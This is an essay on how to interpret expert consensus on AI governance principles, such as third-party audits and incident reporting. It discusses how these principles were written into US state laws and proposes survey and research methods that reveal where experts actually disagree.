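Anthropic answered similar criticism before the statement appeared. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when a departing researcher accused the company of "gambling with our lives", it replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. Anthropic pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen its safeguards. Constantin reports that CAIS cites the same policy against the company, because in February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally.

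On lobbying, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had defended a leaked draft bill in October. He said that policymakers had asked for legislative language, that the draft supplied it for ideas the company had advocated for months, and that it left out some of what Anthropic would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence and rejects it, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is in effect asking for what the bill contains. Readers can check some of these charges against the policy and the bill, but the number of signatures on the statement doesn't help to settle them.

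### What a signature can show

A signature shows that someone was willing to endorse a statement publicly, which can be better evidence of conviction than agreement in an anonymous survey. Imagine that half of a group of experts believe a statement. If signing carries no risk, perhaps 30% of the believers and 10% of the others sign, so 75% of the signatories are believers. If signers could lose friends or funding, those rates might fall to 15% and 1%. The list would be less than half as long, but about 94% of the signatories would be believers.

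The same deterrents make missing names harder to interpret. In the second case, 85% of the believers don't sign, so someone's absence from the list is hardly any evidence that they disagree. The first people to sign a controversial text also take a greater risk than the thousandth, who can see many respected names above their own.

Signatures are most informative when they go against the signatory's interests or usual loyalties. In 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies endorsed a warning that their own field might cause human extinction. This was an unusual thing for an executive to sign, though sceptics could reply that it also advertised how powerful the companies' products were. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as losing allies that helped to make it. If one of those allies signed a statement against Anthropic, readers would learn more than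 they would from the signature of a campaigner who has opposed every AI company for years.

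## What agreement on a vague principle is good for

People who disagree about almost everything may still need to act together, and sometimes they can only agree on a text that leaves their disagreements unresolved. The best-known defence of such agreements comes from law.

### Agreement on cases and on abstractions

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree despite holding different theories of what is right. They agree on the outcome of a case and a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper questions. If an abstraction divides them, they move to something more particular. Sunstein calls an agreement *incompletely theorized* when people reach it without agreeing on the underlying reasons, or on what an abstraction implies.

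Suppose the three members of a company's safety board all vote to delay a model's release by a month. One fears the model could help terrorists, another fears lawsuits, and the third thinks the staff have rushed. They might argue for weeks about when companies in general should delay a release, but the staff still know to wait a month. Sunstein also sees leaving such general questions unsettled as a form of mutual respect, presumably because the board can make a narrow decision without declaring anyone's deepest convictions wrong.

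Experts who endorse an AI principle usually agree on an abstraction and may disagree about every case. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) counts this as one kind of incompletely theorized agreement and considers it crucial to making constitutions. People who would disagree about hate speech can still adopt a constitution that protects freedom of speech.

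Agreement on an abstraction, however, depends more on institutions. Constitutional drafters can leave "freedom of speech" undefined because courts will later decide what it means in each case, and most people will accept the decisions. Experts who endorse outside audits in a survey haven't agreed on who would decide what counts as an audit.

### Rights without reasons

The French philosopher Jacques Maritain gave the classic example of agreement without shared reasons. In his introduction to a UNESCO volume on human rights, published in 1949, he described a meeting where someone was amazed that champions of violently opposed ideologies had drawn up a common list of rights. They replied, "we agree about the rights but on condition no one asks us why". Maritain thought such people could agree on practical conclusions even if each thought the others' reasons were mistaken.

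The volume came out of a 1947 survey for which UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires and received about sixty replies, according to The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). In *Letters to the Contrary*, the anthropologist Goodale recalls a political theorist who cited this survey as proof that all the world's cultures share the principles of human rights. Goodale searched the archives and found 22 replies that UNESCO had left out of the volume, as well as refusals to take part that gave reasons. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, refused because "we are finished with the era of passing general resolutions". Goodale concludes that the survey can't plausibly demonstrate universal agreement. The UN commission responsible for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did not rely on the survey, and voted 8 to 4 against distributing UNESCO's report.

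Gardner argues in *Nature and Rights* that Maritain also misdescribed what people had agreed on. A practical conclusion tells somebody what to do, such as that doctors must not experiment on unwilling patients. But the declaration prohibits "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment", which might or might not cover tear gas, sleep deprivation during interrogations, or spanking a child. Its article on education calls for schooling that promotes tolerance and also gives parents the prior right to choose their children's education, so it doesn't settle what should happen when parents choose an intolerant education. Gardner thinks people can't resolve such conflicts without a shared view of human nature.

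Gardner seems right that most of the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights are abstractions, but they still had content. In December 1948, 48 states voted for the declaration, none voted against it, and eight abstained: Saudi Arabia, six communist states, and South Africa, which was beginning to build apartheid. These governments probably abstained because they saw the text as a threat to their policies.

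Making the declaration's principles specific then took decades and divided its supporters. The UN adopted two binding treaties in 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. The United States, which had voted for the whole declaration, ratified the first treaty in 1992 and has never ratified the second.

### Working together without agreeing

In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that clarity is a poor standard for judging how well organisations communicate. Stating goals ambiguously on purpose, which he called *strategic ambiguity*, can promote "unified diversity", in which people pursue a common aim in their own ways. It also makes change easier. For example, a company committed to "responsible release" can demand more tests as its models improve without announcing a new policy.

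Ambiguity also protects people who already hold privileged positions, which is the least attractive of the effects Eisenberg describes. Staff who trust their director will interpret a vague statement in the director's favour. The Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication* summarises a 1996 case study of a small design company, which raised doubts about whether employees can freely express their own views when managers hold the power. A similar problem arises when an AI company endorses a principle that nobody outside the company can interpret with any authority.

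Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast research that treats ambiguity as a resource with research that treats it as an obstacle to collective action. Both may be right, depending on how closely people need to coordinate. Two laboratories can each pursue "safety" in their own way, but if they share an accident register, they have to record the same kinds of events.

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer's *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989) examines close coordination in the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley, where professional biologists depended on amateur collectors, trappers and a wealthy patron. These people had different aims, but they shared what Star and Griesemer called *boundary objects*, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all to recognise. One example was a map of California. The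 collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline.

Besides flexible objects, the museum relied on strict instructions. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, told collectors how to preserve each animal and record where and when they had caught it. The trappers didn't have to care about evolution as long as they filled in the notes correctly. Similarly, an engineer, an insurer and a regulator could all use one audit report for different purposes, provided somebody had specified what it must contain. They would share much less if they had only the word "audit" in common.

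### What a vague principle can do

A vague principle can exclude some positions. "Developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities" allows two days of testing or six weeks, but it rules out skipping the tests. A vague principle can also put a subject on the agenda, so that a legislature with time for one hearing holds it on audits rather than something few experts care about.

A principle can also shift the burden of justification. Once a company has endorsed audits, it must explain why it skipped one, and its critics no longer have to argue that it needs one. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 had this effect on a larger scale. The Soviet government signed it largely to gain recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and accepted some general language on human rights in return. The next year, dissidents in Moscow founded a group to document Soviet violations of the act. The government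 jailed many of them despite the act, but it could no longer call the human rights standard foreign.

Finally, a vague principle can hold a coalition together until its members settle the details. This helps most when they disagree about facts they can learn in the meantime, such as whether six weeks of testing would find more dangers than two. A year of trials might answer that question, but a quarrel now would only prevent them.

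### Who would sign the negation?

One way to test whether a principle has any content is to ask who would sign its negation. Munn (2022) applies a similar test in *The uselessness of AI ethics* when he asks "who could be against beneficence?" If nobody would sign the negation, a signature on the principle reveals very little.

The negation of "labs ought to commission audits" is "labs need not commission audits", not "labs ought not to commission audits". Hardly anyone would sign the last statement, so treating it as the negation makes the principle look emptier than it is. But a company that prefers to do all its testing in-house could sincerely sign "labs need not commission audits".

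"AI should benefit humanity" does badly on this test. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, observe that most people can agree on such phrases because they involve few real commitments. They contrast this with the pledge by some companies not to develop technology for autonomous weapons, which is specific enough to hold a company to and has many dissenters.

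"Humans must remain in control of AI" falls in between. In 2023 the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who later shared the Turing Award, gave a talk arguing that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and should not fear it. Few experts would go that far, but the principle does exclude a view that a leading researcher has defended.

Testing a principle by asking whether anyone would reject it can mislead when people won't admit to an unpopular view. It then helps to ask who would have to behave differently if everyone followed the principle. A principle may also lack opponents because people have come to accept it. Almost nobody would now sign a defence of slavery, but the prohibition of slavery still restricts what people may do.

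### Critics of principles

Mittelstadt explains the weakness of AI principles by comparing them with the similar principles of medical ethics. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to serve it. They also have centuries of professional norms, committees that turn principles into rules, and boards that can end a doctor's career. AI developers have little of this, and their first duty is to shareholders. He cites a review of studies which found that a code of ethics has a discernible effect on unethical behaviour only when an organisation enforces it and makes it part of its culture.

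This is strong evidence against relying on principles alone, which is all Mittelstadt claims. He grants that principles can focus public debate, and some of his proposals, such as licensing developers of high-risk systems, would supply what medicine has and AI lacks. A defender of vague agreement can accept this and still reply that a profession has to name its aims before anyone can enforce them. Mittelstadt's more worrying point is that declarations of principle give policymakers a reason not to regulate, so naming the aims could prevent their enforcement.

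Whittlestone and colleagues focus mainly on conflicts between principles. A British House of Lords committee declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. But some algorithms diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors and can't give such an explanation, so the committee's rule could lead to avoidable deaths. An expert may endorse both explanation and better medicine without noticing that a hospital might have to choose between them. Whittlestone and colleagues therefore want the field to study these tensions directly.

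They also suggest a defence of principles. Many tensions are not strict trade-offs and depend on current technology, so recognising one can direct research towards removing it, as has happened with methods that make accurate systems easier to interpret. People have to value both accuracy and explanation before they see the conflict between them as a problem worth solving. Vague agreement on the two values may be enough for that, although it won't settle what the hospital should do this year.

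Munn makes the harshest case against AI principles, calling them "meaningless", isolated from industry culture, and toothless. One declaration calls for AI to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, but data centres that serve people may damage the climate that other animals depend on. He cites interviews at five companies where everyone considered ethics important but nobody said their AI work took it into account. He also argues that principles are dangerous because, in a "zero-sum world", they divert money and expertise from better projects.

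These interviews show that principles may leave engineers' daily work unchanged, but they don't show that principles fail to influence legislators. Munn also offers no evidence that the money spent on principles would otherwise have gone to anything better. As alternatives, he recommends auditing, transparency and accountability, which are among the most widely endorsed principles and need specifying as much as fairness does. He does point to more concrete versions, such as standard datasheets that record how developers collected their data. His argument is therefore a better case for specifying principles than for having none.

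### A consensus process for AI policy

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes a more careful way to produce expert agreement. He argues that AI policy has ways of generating evidence and some ways of summarising it, but no established process for forming a consensus. NeurIPS is the leading AI research conference, with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024. He recommends that it try a standing working group, a track for papers that aim at consensus, and public debates with surveys before and after the conference.

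His model is the IPCC, whose authors reach conclusions by discussion instead of voting. He concedes that seeking consensus has led the IPCC to focus on expected outcomes and play down extreme ones. That would be a serious fault in assessing AI, where experts disagree most about the extreme risks. He also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI industry funding, but thinks it could manage the conflicts of interest.

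Bommasani gives three answers to the objection that AI researchers are too divided. First, climate scientists also disagreed vehemently early on, so AI researchers should try to agree before giving up. Second, people with opposed priorities can still agree on some goals, such as better tools for measuring what AI systems do. Third, where researchers are uncertain, they can agree on how to reduce the uncertainty. For example, experts broadly accept that the risk of releasing a model openly should be judged by the danger it adds to what people could already do without it, called its *marginal* risk, though they disagree about how large that added danger is.

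The last two answers show that agreement is possible, though it comes partly from moving to a more general question. "Better measurement" would do poorly on the negation test. The agreement on marginal risk has more substance because it rules out the argument that an open model is dangerous just because it can answer a dangerous question. Even so, two experts could measure marginal risk against different baselines, one comparing the model with a search engine and the other with the best model already available.

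Bommasani's suggested topics are more demanding. One is which tests of AI models are valid enough for regulators to use. Another is how a law should decide which models it covers. Some researchers favour a threshold based on the computing power used in training, others consider computing power a poor guide to risk, and others would use it only alongside other measures. A consensus on that question would have been useful in California in 2024.

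### From the 2023 survey to state law

In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98% of respondents endorsed third-party audits and 96% endorsed reporting accidents and near misses. SB 1047, the California bill that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported and OpenAI opposed, included specific versions of both practices. It applied to models that took more than a set amount of computing power and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them if they broke the rules and serious harm followed.

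Leading researchers split over the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford objected that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and that the shutdown rule would discourage open release. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

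Opposition to the bill does not show that the experts' agreement on audits had collapsed. The critics objected mainly to its provisions on liability, shutdown and which models it covered, and someone can reject a bill without rejecting every clause in it. The critics and the survey's respondents may also have been different people. The survey drew mainly on specialists in AGI safety and governance, while LeCun, Ng and Li were known for their work in other parts of the field.

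Li's later work suggests that some of the agreement was substantive. After the veto, Newsom asked Li and other scholars for advice. In June 2025, the group she led with two colleagues published a report favouring incident reporting and independent assessment of models. So researchers on both sides of the dispute over SB 1047 supported these practices, at least in general terms.

The laws that followed kept incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Survey respondents who wanted "reporting" might accept either deadline, but an agency that hears of an accident after two weeks has lost most of its chance to limit the damage. California partly addresses this by requiring a report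 within 24 hours when there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

California's law omits or narrows other parts of the surveyed practice. The statement that 96% endorsed covered near misses, but three of the four kinds of incident in the law require that someone has already been harmed. The statement also called for reports to other labs and to governments, while the law requires reports only to the state.

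Audits fared worse. An early draft of SB 53 required them, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. California's developers only have to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, so a company that used none can comply by saying so. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes the Illinois law, signed that month, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, five years after the survey. Respondents endorsed auditing each powerful model before deployment, but under an annual requirement a developer could release a model in February and not have an audit until December.

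Expert opinion was only one influence on these laws. Companies lobbied for and against them. In 2025, a political fund backed by technology investors and executives announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the New York bill. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, then agreed with the governor to lower the maximum to $1 million.

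## Survey questions that bring hidden disagreement out

The legislators who wrote audits and incident reports into law had to decide when audits should happen and how quickly companies should report. Schuett and colleagues could have asked their experts about the same choices in 2023, but the experts could not express opinions about such details by rating a general statement on a five-point scale. Other kinds of survey question let them do so, and most of these are decades old.

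### Every task or every occupation

Wording can change experts' answers a great deal, even when the question looks precise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading venues. One random group estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group estimated the same for every *occupation*. The table gives the year by which each group's combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

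| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 survey of 352 respondents in which the gap between the forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation first appeared. The gap has exceeded sixty years in every published round. This is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one.

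Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the difference. Only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made automation seem harder. Or the two groups may have interpreted the questions differently. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only because they read the word "occupation", or assumed that an occupation would count as automated only if employers adopted the machines, although both questions were only about what would be feasible.

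The answers also depended on which number respondents had to supply. Those given a year and asked for the probability put the 50% point for every task 34 years away, while those given a probability and asked for the year put it 17 years away.

These dates are no longer current. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 and promised in its methods *FAQ* to release the results soon. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still relied on the 2023 figures.

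Some changes of wording hardly affect the answers. AI Impacts asked about the risk of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in three ways. One version set a limit of 100 years, and another mentioned loss of control. In 2023, the median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%. In a different study that AI Impacts cites, respondents first read about unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than those given by people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that this result would hold widely.

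Researchers therefore can't assume that a question's wording doesn't affect the answers, and comparing separate surveys is a poor way to find out. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down. The polls used different questions and different samples, so the range can't be attributed to wording alone. Randomly assigning respondents within one survey to different wordings removes the difference in samples.

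### Asking what the question meant

The most direct way to find out how people read a statement is to ask them. In a *cognitive interview*, a few test respondents think aloud while they answer, or a researcher asks them questions such as "What did you take 'audit' to mean?" AI Impacts tested its questions this way. Every respondent sees the same wording, so any differences in interpretation come from the respondents.

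Interviews with a dozen people can show that an interpretation exists, but not how common it is. To measure that, a researcher can add a follow-up question to the main survey. For example, a random fifth of the respondents who endorse audits might see a text box with the request "Describe the audit you had in mind". Someone then has to use judgment to sort the descriptions into categories.

A probe can also prompt experts to invent the interpretation it is meant to discover. An expert who has never thought about what an audit involves will probably still give a sensible description when asked for one. The probe should therefore allow the answer "I had nothing specific in mind", and the share of experts who choose it would be worth publishing.

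Respondents' written comments helped AI Impacts see a weakness in its survey. Some mentioned risks other than extinction, so the organisation concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction and how much to other kinds of permanent disempowerment.

Defining a term reduces misunderstanding, at least among the public. In 1997 the psychologists Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad had people answer official survey questions about fictional situations, such as whether buying a floor lamp counted as buying household furniture. In awkward cases like this, answers matched the official definition 28% of the time when interviewers could only repeat the question, and 87% when they could explain it. But a definition also hides how people would have read the word without it, so a survey should ask respondents what they take the word to mean before defining it.

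Researchers can misread their own questions too. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. A critical post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), points out that one question asked what percentage of the panel would describe progress by the end of 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The institute reported the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid.

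### Where assent stops

Another approach is to give experts increasingly demanding versions of a principle and record the last one each accepts. For audits, the series might begin with "outsiders should examine powerful models", then add "before release", then "for at least two weeks", then raise the minimum to six weeks, and finally add "and the developer must wait for the result". If 98% accept the first version and 40% the last, the figures in between show which change lost the most support.

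*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That figure combines people who want slightly slower progress with people who want none. A poll of the American public separated slowing from stopping. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow development "but not stop it".

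Similarly, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of academics who use ChatGPT, found that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The 250 respondents had imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). Respondents could agree that AI would bring the discovery sooner but disagree about whether it would save a month or nine years.

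A series like this works only if everyone who accepts a demanding version also accepts the milder ones. An expert who thinks a two-week audit gives false reassurance might reject it but accept a six-week one. The order of the questions can also affect answers, since people who have said "yes" three times may feel they should continue, or may look for a place to stop. Researchers can check for this effect by starting half of the respondents at the demanding end.

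### Making experts choose

People can call everything important if they rate each thing separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll of American adults in which about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said so of protecting workers. Most also gave the environment and economic growth high importance, and about half did the same for innovation. These answers don't show how much growth people would give up to protect workers.

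Ranking makes experts put items in order, as the 2026 Delphi study did by asking each expert for their top three risks, but ranking fifty practices would be tiring. *Best-worst* questions are easier. They show a few items at a time, such as four, and ask which matters most and which matters least. An item's score is the number of times people chose it as mattering most minus the number of times they chose it as mattering least, with the difference divided by the number of times they saw it. An expert needs only five sets of four to see each of ten practices twice, but 25 sets if there are fifty practices.

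The scores are purely relative. An expert who thinks all ten practices are essential can produce the same scores as one who thinks they are all useless, so the survey also has to ask which practices are worth adopting at all.

A *budget* question shows how much more one item matters to an expert than another. If experts divide 100 points of safety spending among ten practices, one may give audits 60 points and another 5, though both strongly agree that labs should commission them. Money is a poor measure of some burdens, however, and weeks of delay might be a better unit for audits.

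In a *conjoint experiment*, respondents choose between packages of several features, each of which the researcher has set at random. Americans chose between hypothetical candidates this way in the experiment on democratic principles. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can estimate how much the auditor matters on average by comparing all the packages with one auditor to all those with another. But if half of the experts insist on a public agency as auditor and the other half refuse one, the average effect is about zero, the same as if nobody cared.

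### Cases, and a correction for personal scales

Two experts can agree about a case and still choose different points on a scale because one of them is generally harder to please. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, devised a correction for this. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address their concerns, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then rated several imaginary characters in short descriptions called *anchoring vignettes*. The characters ranged from Alison, whose neighbours are about to vote out their representative over a lack of clean water, to Moses, who also lacks clean water but cannot vote and "suffers in silence".

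In the raw answers, Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents did, even though Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. Adjusting the answers using the vignettes reversed the result, and 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of Moses, a character in the vignettes.

The simplest version of the correction replaces each person's rating with where it falls among that person's ratings of the vignettes. Suppose two experts rate how thoroughly outsiders examine AI models today, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then rate three imaginary audits.

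| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 3 | 2 |
| A two-day review of documents | 2 | 1 |
| Two weeks of testing with a customer's access | 4 | 2 |
| Six weeks of testing with full access | 5 | 4 |

Expert A scores current practice higher than Expert B does, but places it between the first two audits in thoroughness. Expert B considers it as thorough as the second audit. Expert B therefore thinks more highly of current practice but scores more harshly.

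The method assumes that each person uses the scale the same way when rating herself (or current practice) as when rating the vignettes. It also assumes that everyone sees the same amount of the quality in each vignette, apart from random error, and measures it along the same dimension. King and colleagues note that the second assumption would fail if some respondents took "say in government" to mean elections and others took it to mean personal connections.

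A vague principle puts that second assumption in doubt, and the order in which experts rank the vignettes can partly test it. Suppose one vignette describes a government inspector who examines a model for two days, and another describes a firm hired by the developer that examines a model for six weeks. If all the experts rate the six-week audit higher but give it different numbers, they may differ only in how they use the scale. If half of them prefer the inspector's audit because they value independence more than time, the experts have different ideas of a good audit, and no rescaling should remove that difference.

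Experts may need the correction less than the public does. In *Anchoring the Experts*, Bakker, Edwards and colleagues (2014) gave vignettes to specialists who place European political parties on ideological scales. They found little sign that specialists in different countries used the economic scale differently.

The original advice was to ask for the self-rating before the vignettes. Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, tested the opposite order and found that reading the vignettes first led people to understand the scale more uniformly. A survey about principles should therefore present the vignettes after the principle if the aim is to find out how people interpret it unaided.

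### Letting respondents reject the question

Some experts who endorse a principle might have preferred to say that it was too vague to judge. Philosophers had this option in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which put 100 questions to 1,785 of them and is reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023). Besides accepting or leaning towards a listed view, respondents could answer that the question was "too unclear to answer" or that there was no fact of the matter. They could also accept several views, reject them all, propose an alternative, or say that they were undecided or not familiar enough with the issue.

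On free will, about 59% favoured compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if earlier causes determine what they do. Another 19% favoured libertarianism, the view that people have free will but wouldn't if earlier causes determined what they do. About 11% thought there was no free will, and roughly one in ten gave some other answer. On Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two from someone who has predicted your choice, 39% would take both boxes, 31% would take only one, and roughly 30% chose neither option. Counting only those who picked a side would have produced a 56% majority for taking both.

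Some of these philosophers gave the other answers because they were undecided or had a reason to reject both choices, not because they were confused. This is a reason to report "too unclear" separately. In the AI survey, an expert who found a statement unclear could only choose "I don't know" or the midpoint, and experts could also choose either one for other reasons.

Extra answers such as "the question is unclear" can't fix badly chosen options. Many philosophers complained that the listed views were neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and Bourget and Chalmers agreed in *Editors' thoughts*. Extra answers also tempt people who don't want to think. A short follow-up, "Which word is unclear?", would make choosing "unclear" slightly harder and far more informative.

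### The audit question redesigned

Combining these methods would turn "AI developers should commission third-party audits" into a short module. It would begin with that sentence and the usual five answers, and then ask respondents to describe the audit they had in mind. Five questions would follow:

1. Who should choose the auditor: the developer or a public agency?
2. What access should the auditor have: only what paying customers have, or also the model's internal workings and the developer's test records?
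3. When should audits happen: before every release of a powerful model, or only before a developer's first such release each year?
4. If a model fails, should the developer publish the result, or also hold the model back until it has fixed the problem?
5. How long may an audit delay a release: up to two weeks or up to six?

Respondents could also answer "either", "neither" or "too unclear". With two options for each of five features, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible packages.

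The answers in the next table are invented. Of 100 experts, 98 endorse the principle, and they fall into four groups. Each expert accepts only the options listed for her group.

| Number of experts | Who chooses | Access | Timing | After a failure | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Agency | Full | Every release | Hold back | Six weeks |
| 24 | Developer | Full | Every release | Publish | Two weeks |
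| 22 | Agency | Customer's | Every release | Hold back | Two weeks |
| 22 | Developer | Customer's | First each year | Publish | Two weeks |
| **Majority choice** | Agency (52) | Full (54) | Every release (76) | Hold back (52) | Two weeks (68) |

The principle has 98% support, but the most popular package has only 30%. A committee that settled each feature by majority vote would adopt the package in the last row, which nobody in the table accepts.

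The result depends on how firmly the experts hold their positions. If every expert would accept a package that differs from their own in one feature, the package in the last row would have 52 supporters. The first group would settle for two weeks, and the third would grant full access. But the third group might have refused full access because they fear someone will steal the model, in which case they won't compromise.

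The last part of the module should therefore test compromises. Each expert could see six pairs of random packages, choose the better one in each pair, and say whether each package would be better than no audit requirement. With 120 experts, that makes 1,440 judgments of packages, or about 45 for each of the 32. The researchers should publish the range of answers as well as the averages. In the invented data, every expert insists on either the agency or the developer, but because they are almost evenly divided, the choice would seem to matter little on average.

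### Three objections

One objection is that specific questions invite quibbles, so an expert who rejects a six-week requirement only because she wants a longer one looks like an opponent of audits. Asking respondents to compare the proposal with having no requirement at all helps, because it separates those who think the scheme is flawed from those who think it is harmful. Researchers could also test whether any added detail reduces support by giving some respondents a version with a harmless addition, such as a rule that the auditor must report in writing. If that version also loses support, the loss from more substantial details is partly a reaction to added detail in general, rather than to their content.

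Busy experts may also abandon a long survey. If the module takes five minutes per practice, it would take over four hours to cover all 50 practices in the AI survey, which the median respondent finished in 11 minutes. AI Impacts keeps its survey short by sending most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents. It also pays people about $50, and 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the final page. Sampling questions this way works with thousands of respondents, but a question sent to a tenth of a 51-person panel would reach only about five people. Researchers with a small panel would do better to use a quick survey to choose two or three practices and then study those in depth.

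The most serious objection is that survey designers can manufacture disagreement as easily as consensus. Suppose 90% of experts accept each part of a package, and their views of the parts are independent. A package with five parts has 59% support (0.9⁵), but one with ten has only 35% (0.9¹⁰). Anyone who wants to make audits look controversial can keep adding parts. A designer could also offer only unattractive options, or leave out a popular compromise such as an auditor chosen from a public list.

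Researchers can guard against this by taking the options from real laws and bills, and by having both supporters and critics of audits approve the list before the survey begins. They should report support for each part alongside support for the whole. The module still relies on candid answers, so an expert who hides her doubts about the principle may also hide her doubts about the packages, unless the researchers add the tools for sensitive questions.

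### How many experts a fair test needs

If a survey randomly assigned respondents to abstract or specific wording, one group would see the original sentence and the other might see this version: "Before every release of a powerful model, AI developers should give an auditor chosen by a public agency full access for up to two weeks, and hold the model back until they have fixed any failure."

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall in support from 95% to 75%. By the usual standards, they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of experts needed in each group is approximately

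*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.95, *p*₂ is 0.75 and *p̄* is their average, 0.85. This gives

*n* = [1.96 × 0.505 + 0.84 × 0.485]² / 0.2² ≈ 49

The formula is rough when support is close to 100%, because only two or three people in the first group would disagree. A standard correction raises the number to 59 per group, so the researchers should aim for about 120 experts in total. That would take about 220 invitations at the reply rate in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, or 800 at the 15% rate that AI Impacts achieved in 2023.

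A panel of 51 split into two groups would have only about an even chance of detecting the fall. By the uncorrected formula, detecting a smaller fall, from 95% to 85%, takes about 141 experts in each group, nearly three times as many.

Comparing four specific versions with the original sentence would take five groups of 59, or 295 experts. That is nearly six times the size of the panel that endorsed audits in 2023, but about a tenth of the number who answered the AI Impacts survey that year.

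## Methods that locate where experts part

A survey can show that half of a panel rejects a public agency as auditor, but it seldom shows why or what evidence would change their minds. Researchers can find that out by having opponents work together or by examining arguments experts have already made in public.

### How opponents agree on a test

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people with opposing views design a study together. Each side must describe the other's position fairly, and both must agree on what evidence would count for each view before anyone collects it. They often have a neutral arbiter to settle disputes.

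Suppose one expert wants six weeks of outside testing before a model's release and another thinks two weeks are enough. They could have two equally skilled teams test the same ten models, one for two weeks and the other for six. Before the tests, the experts would define a dangerous capability and agree that the second expert will concede if the six-week team finds one in at least three models that the two-week team cleared. If that happens and the second expert still objects to six weeks, the objection is probably to the delay.

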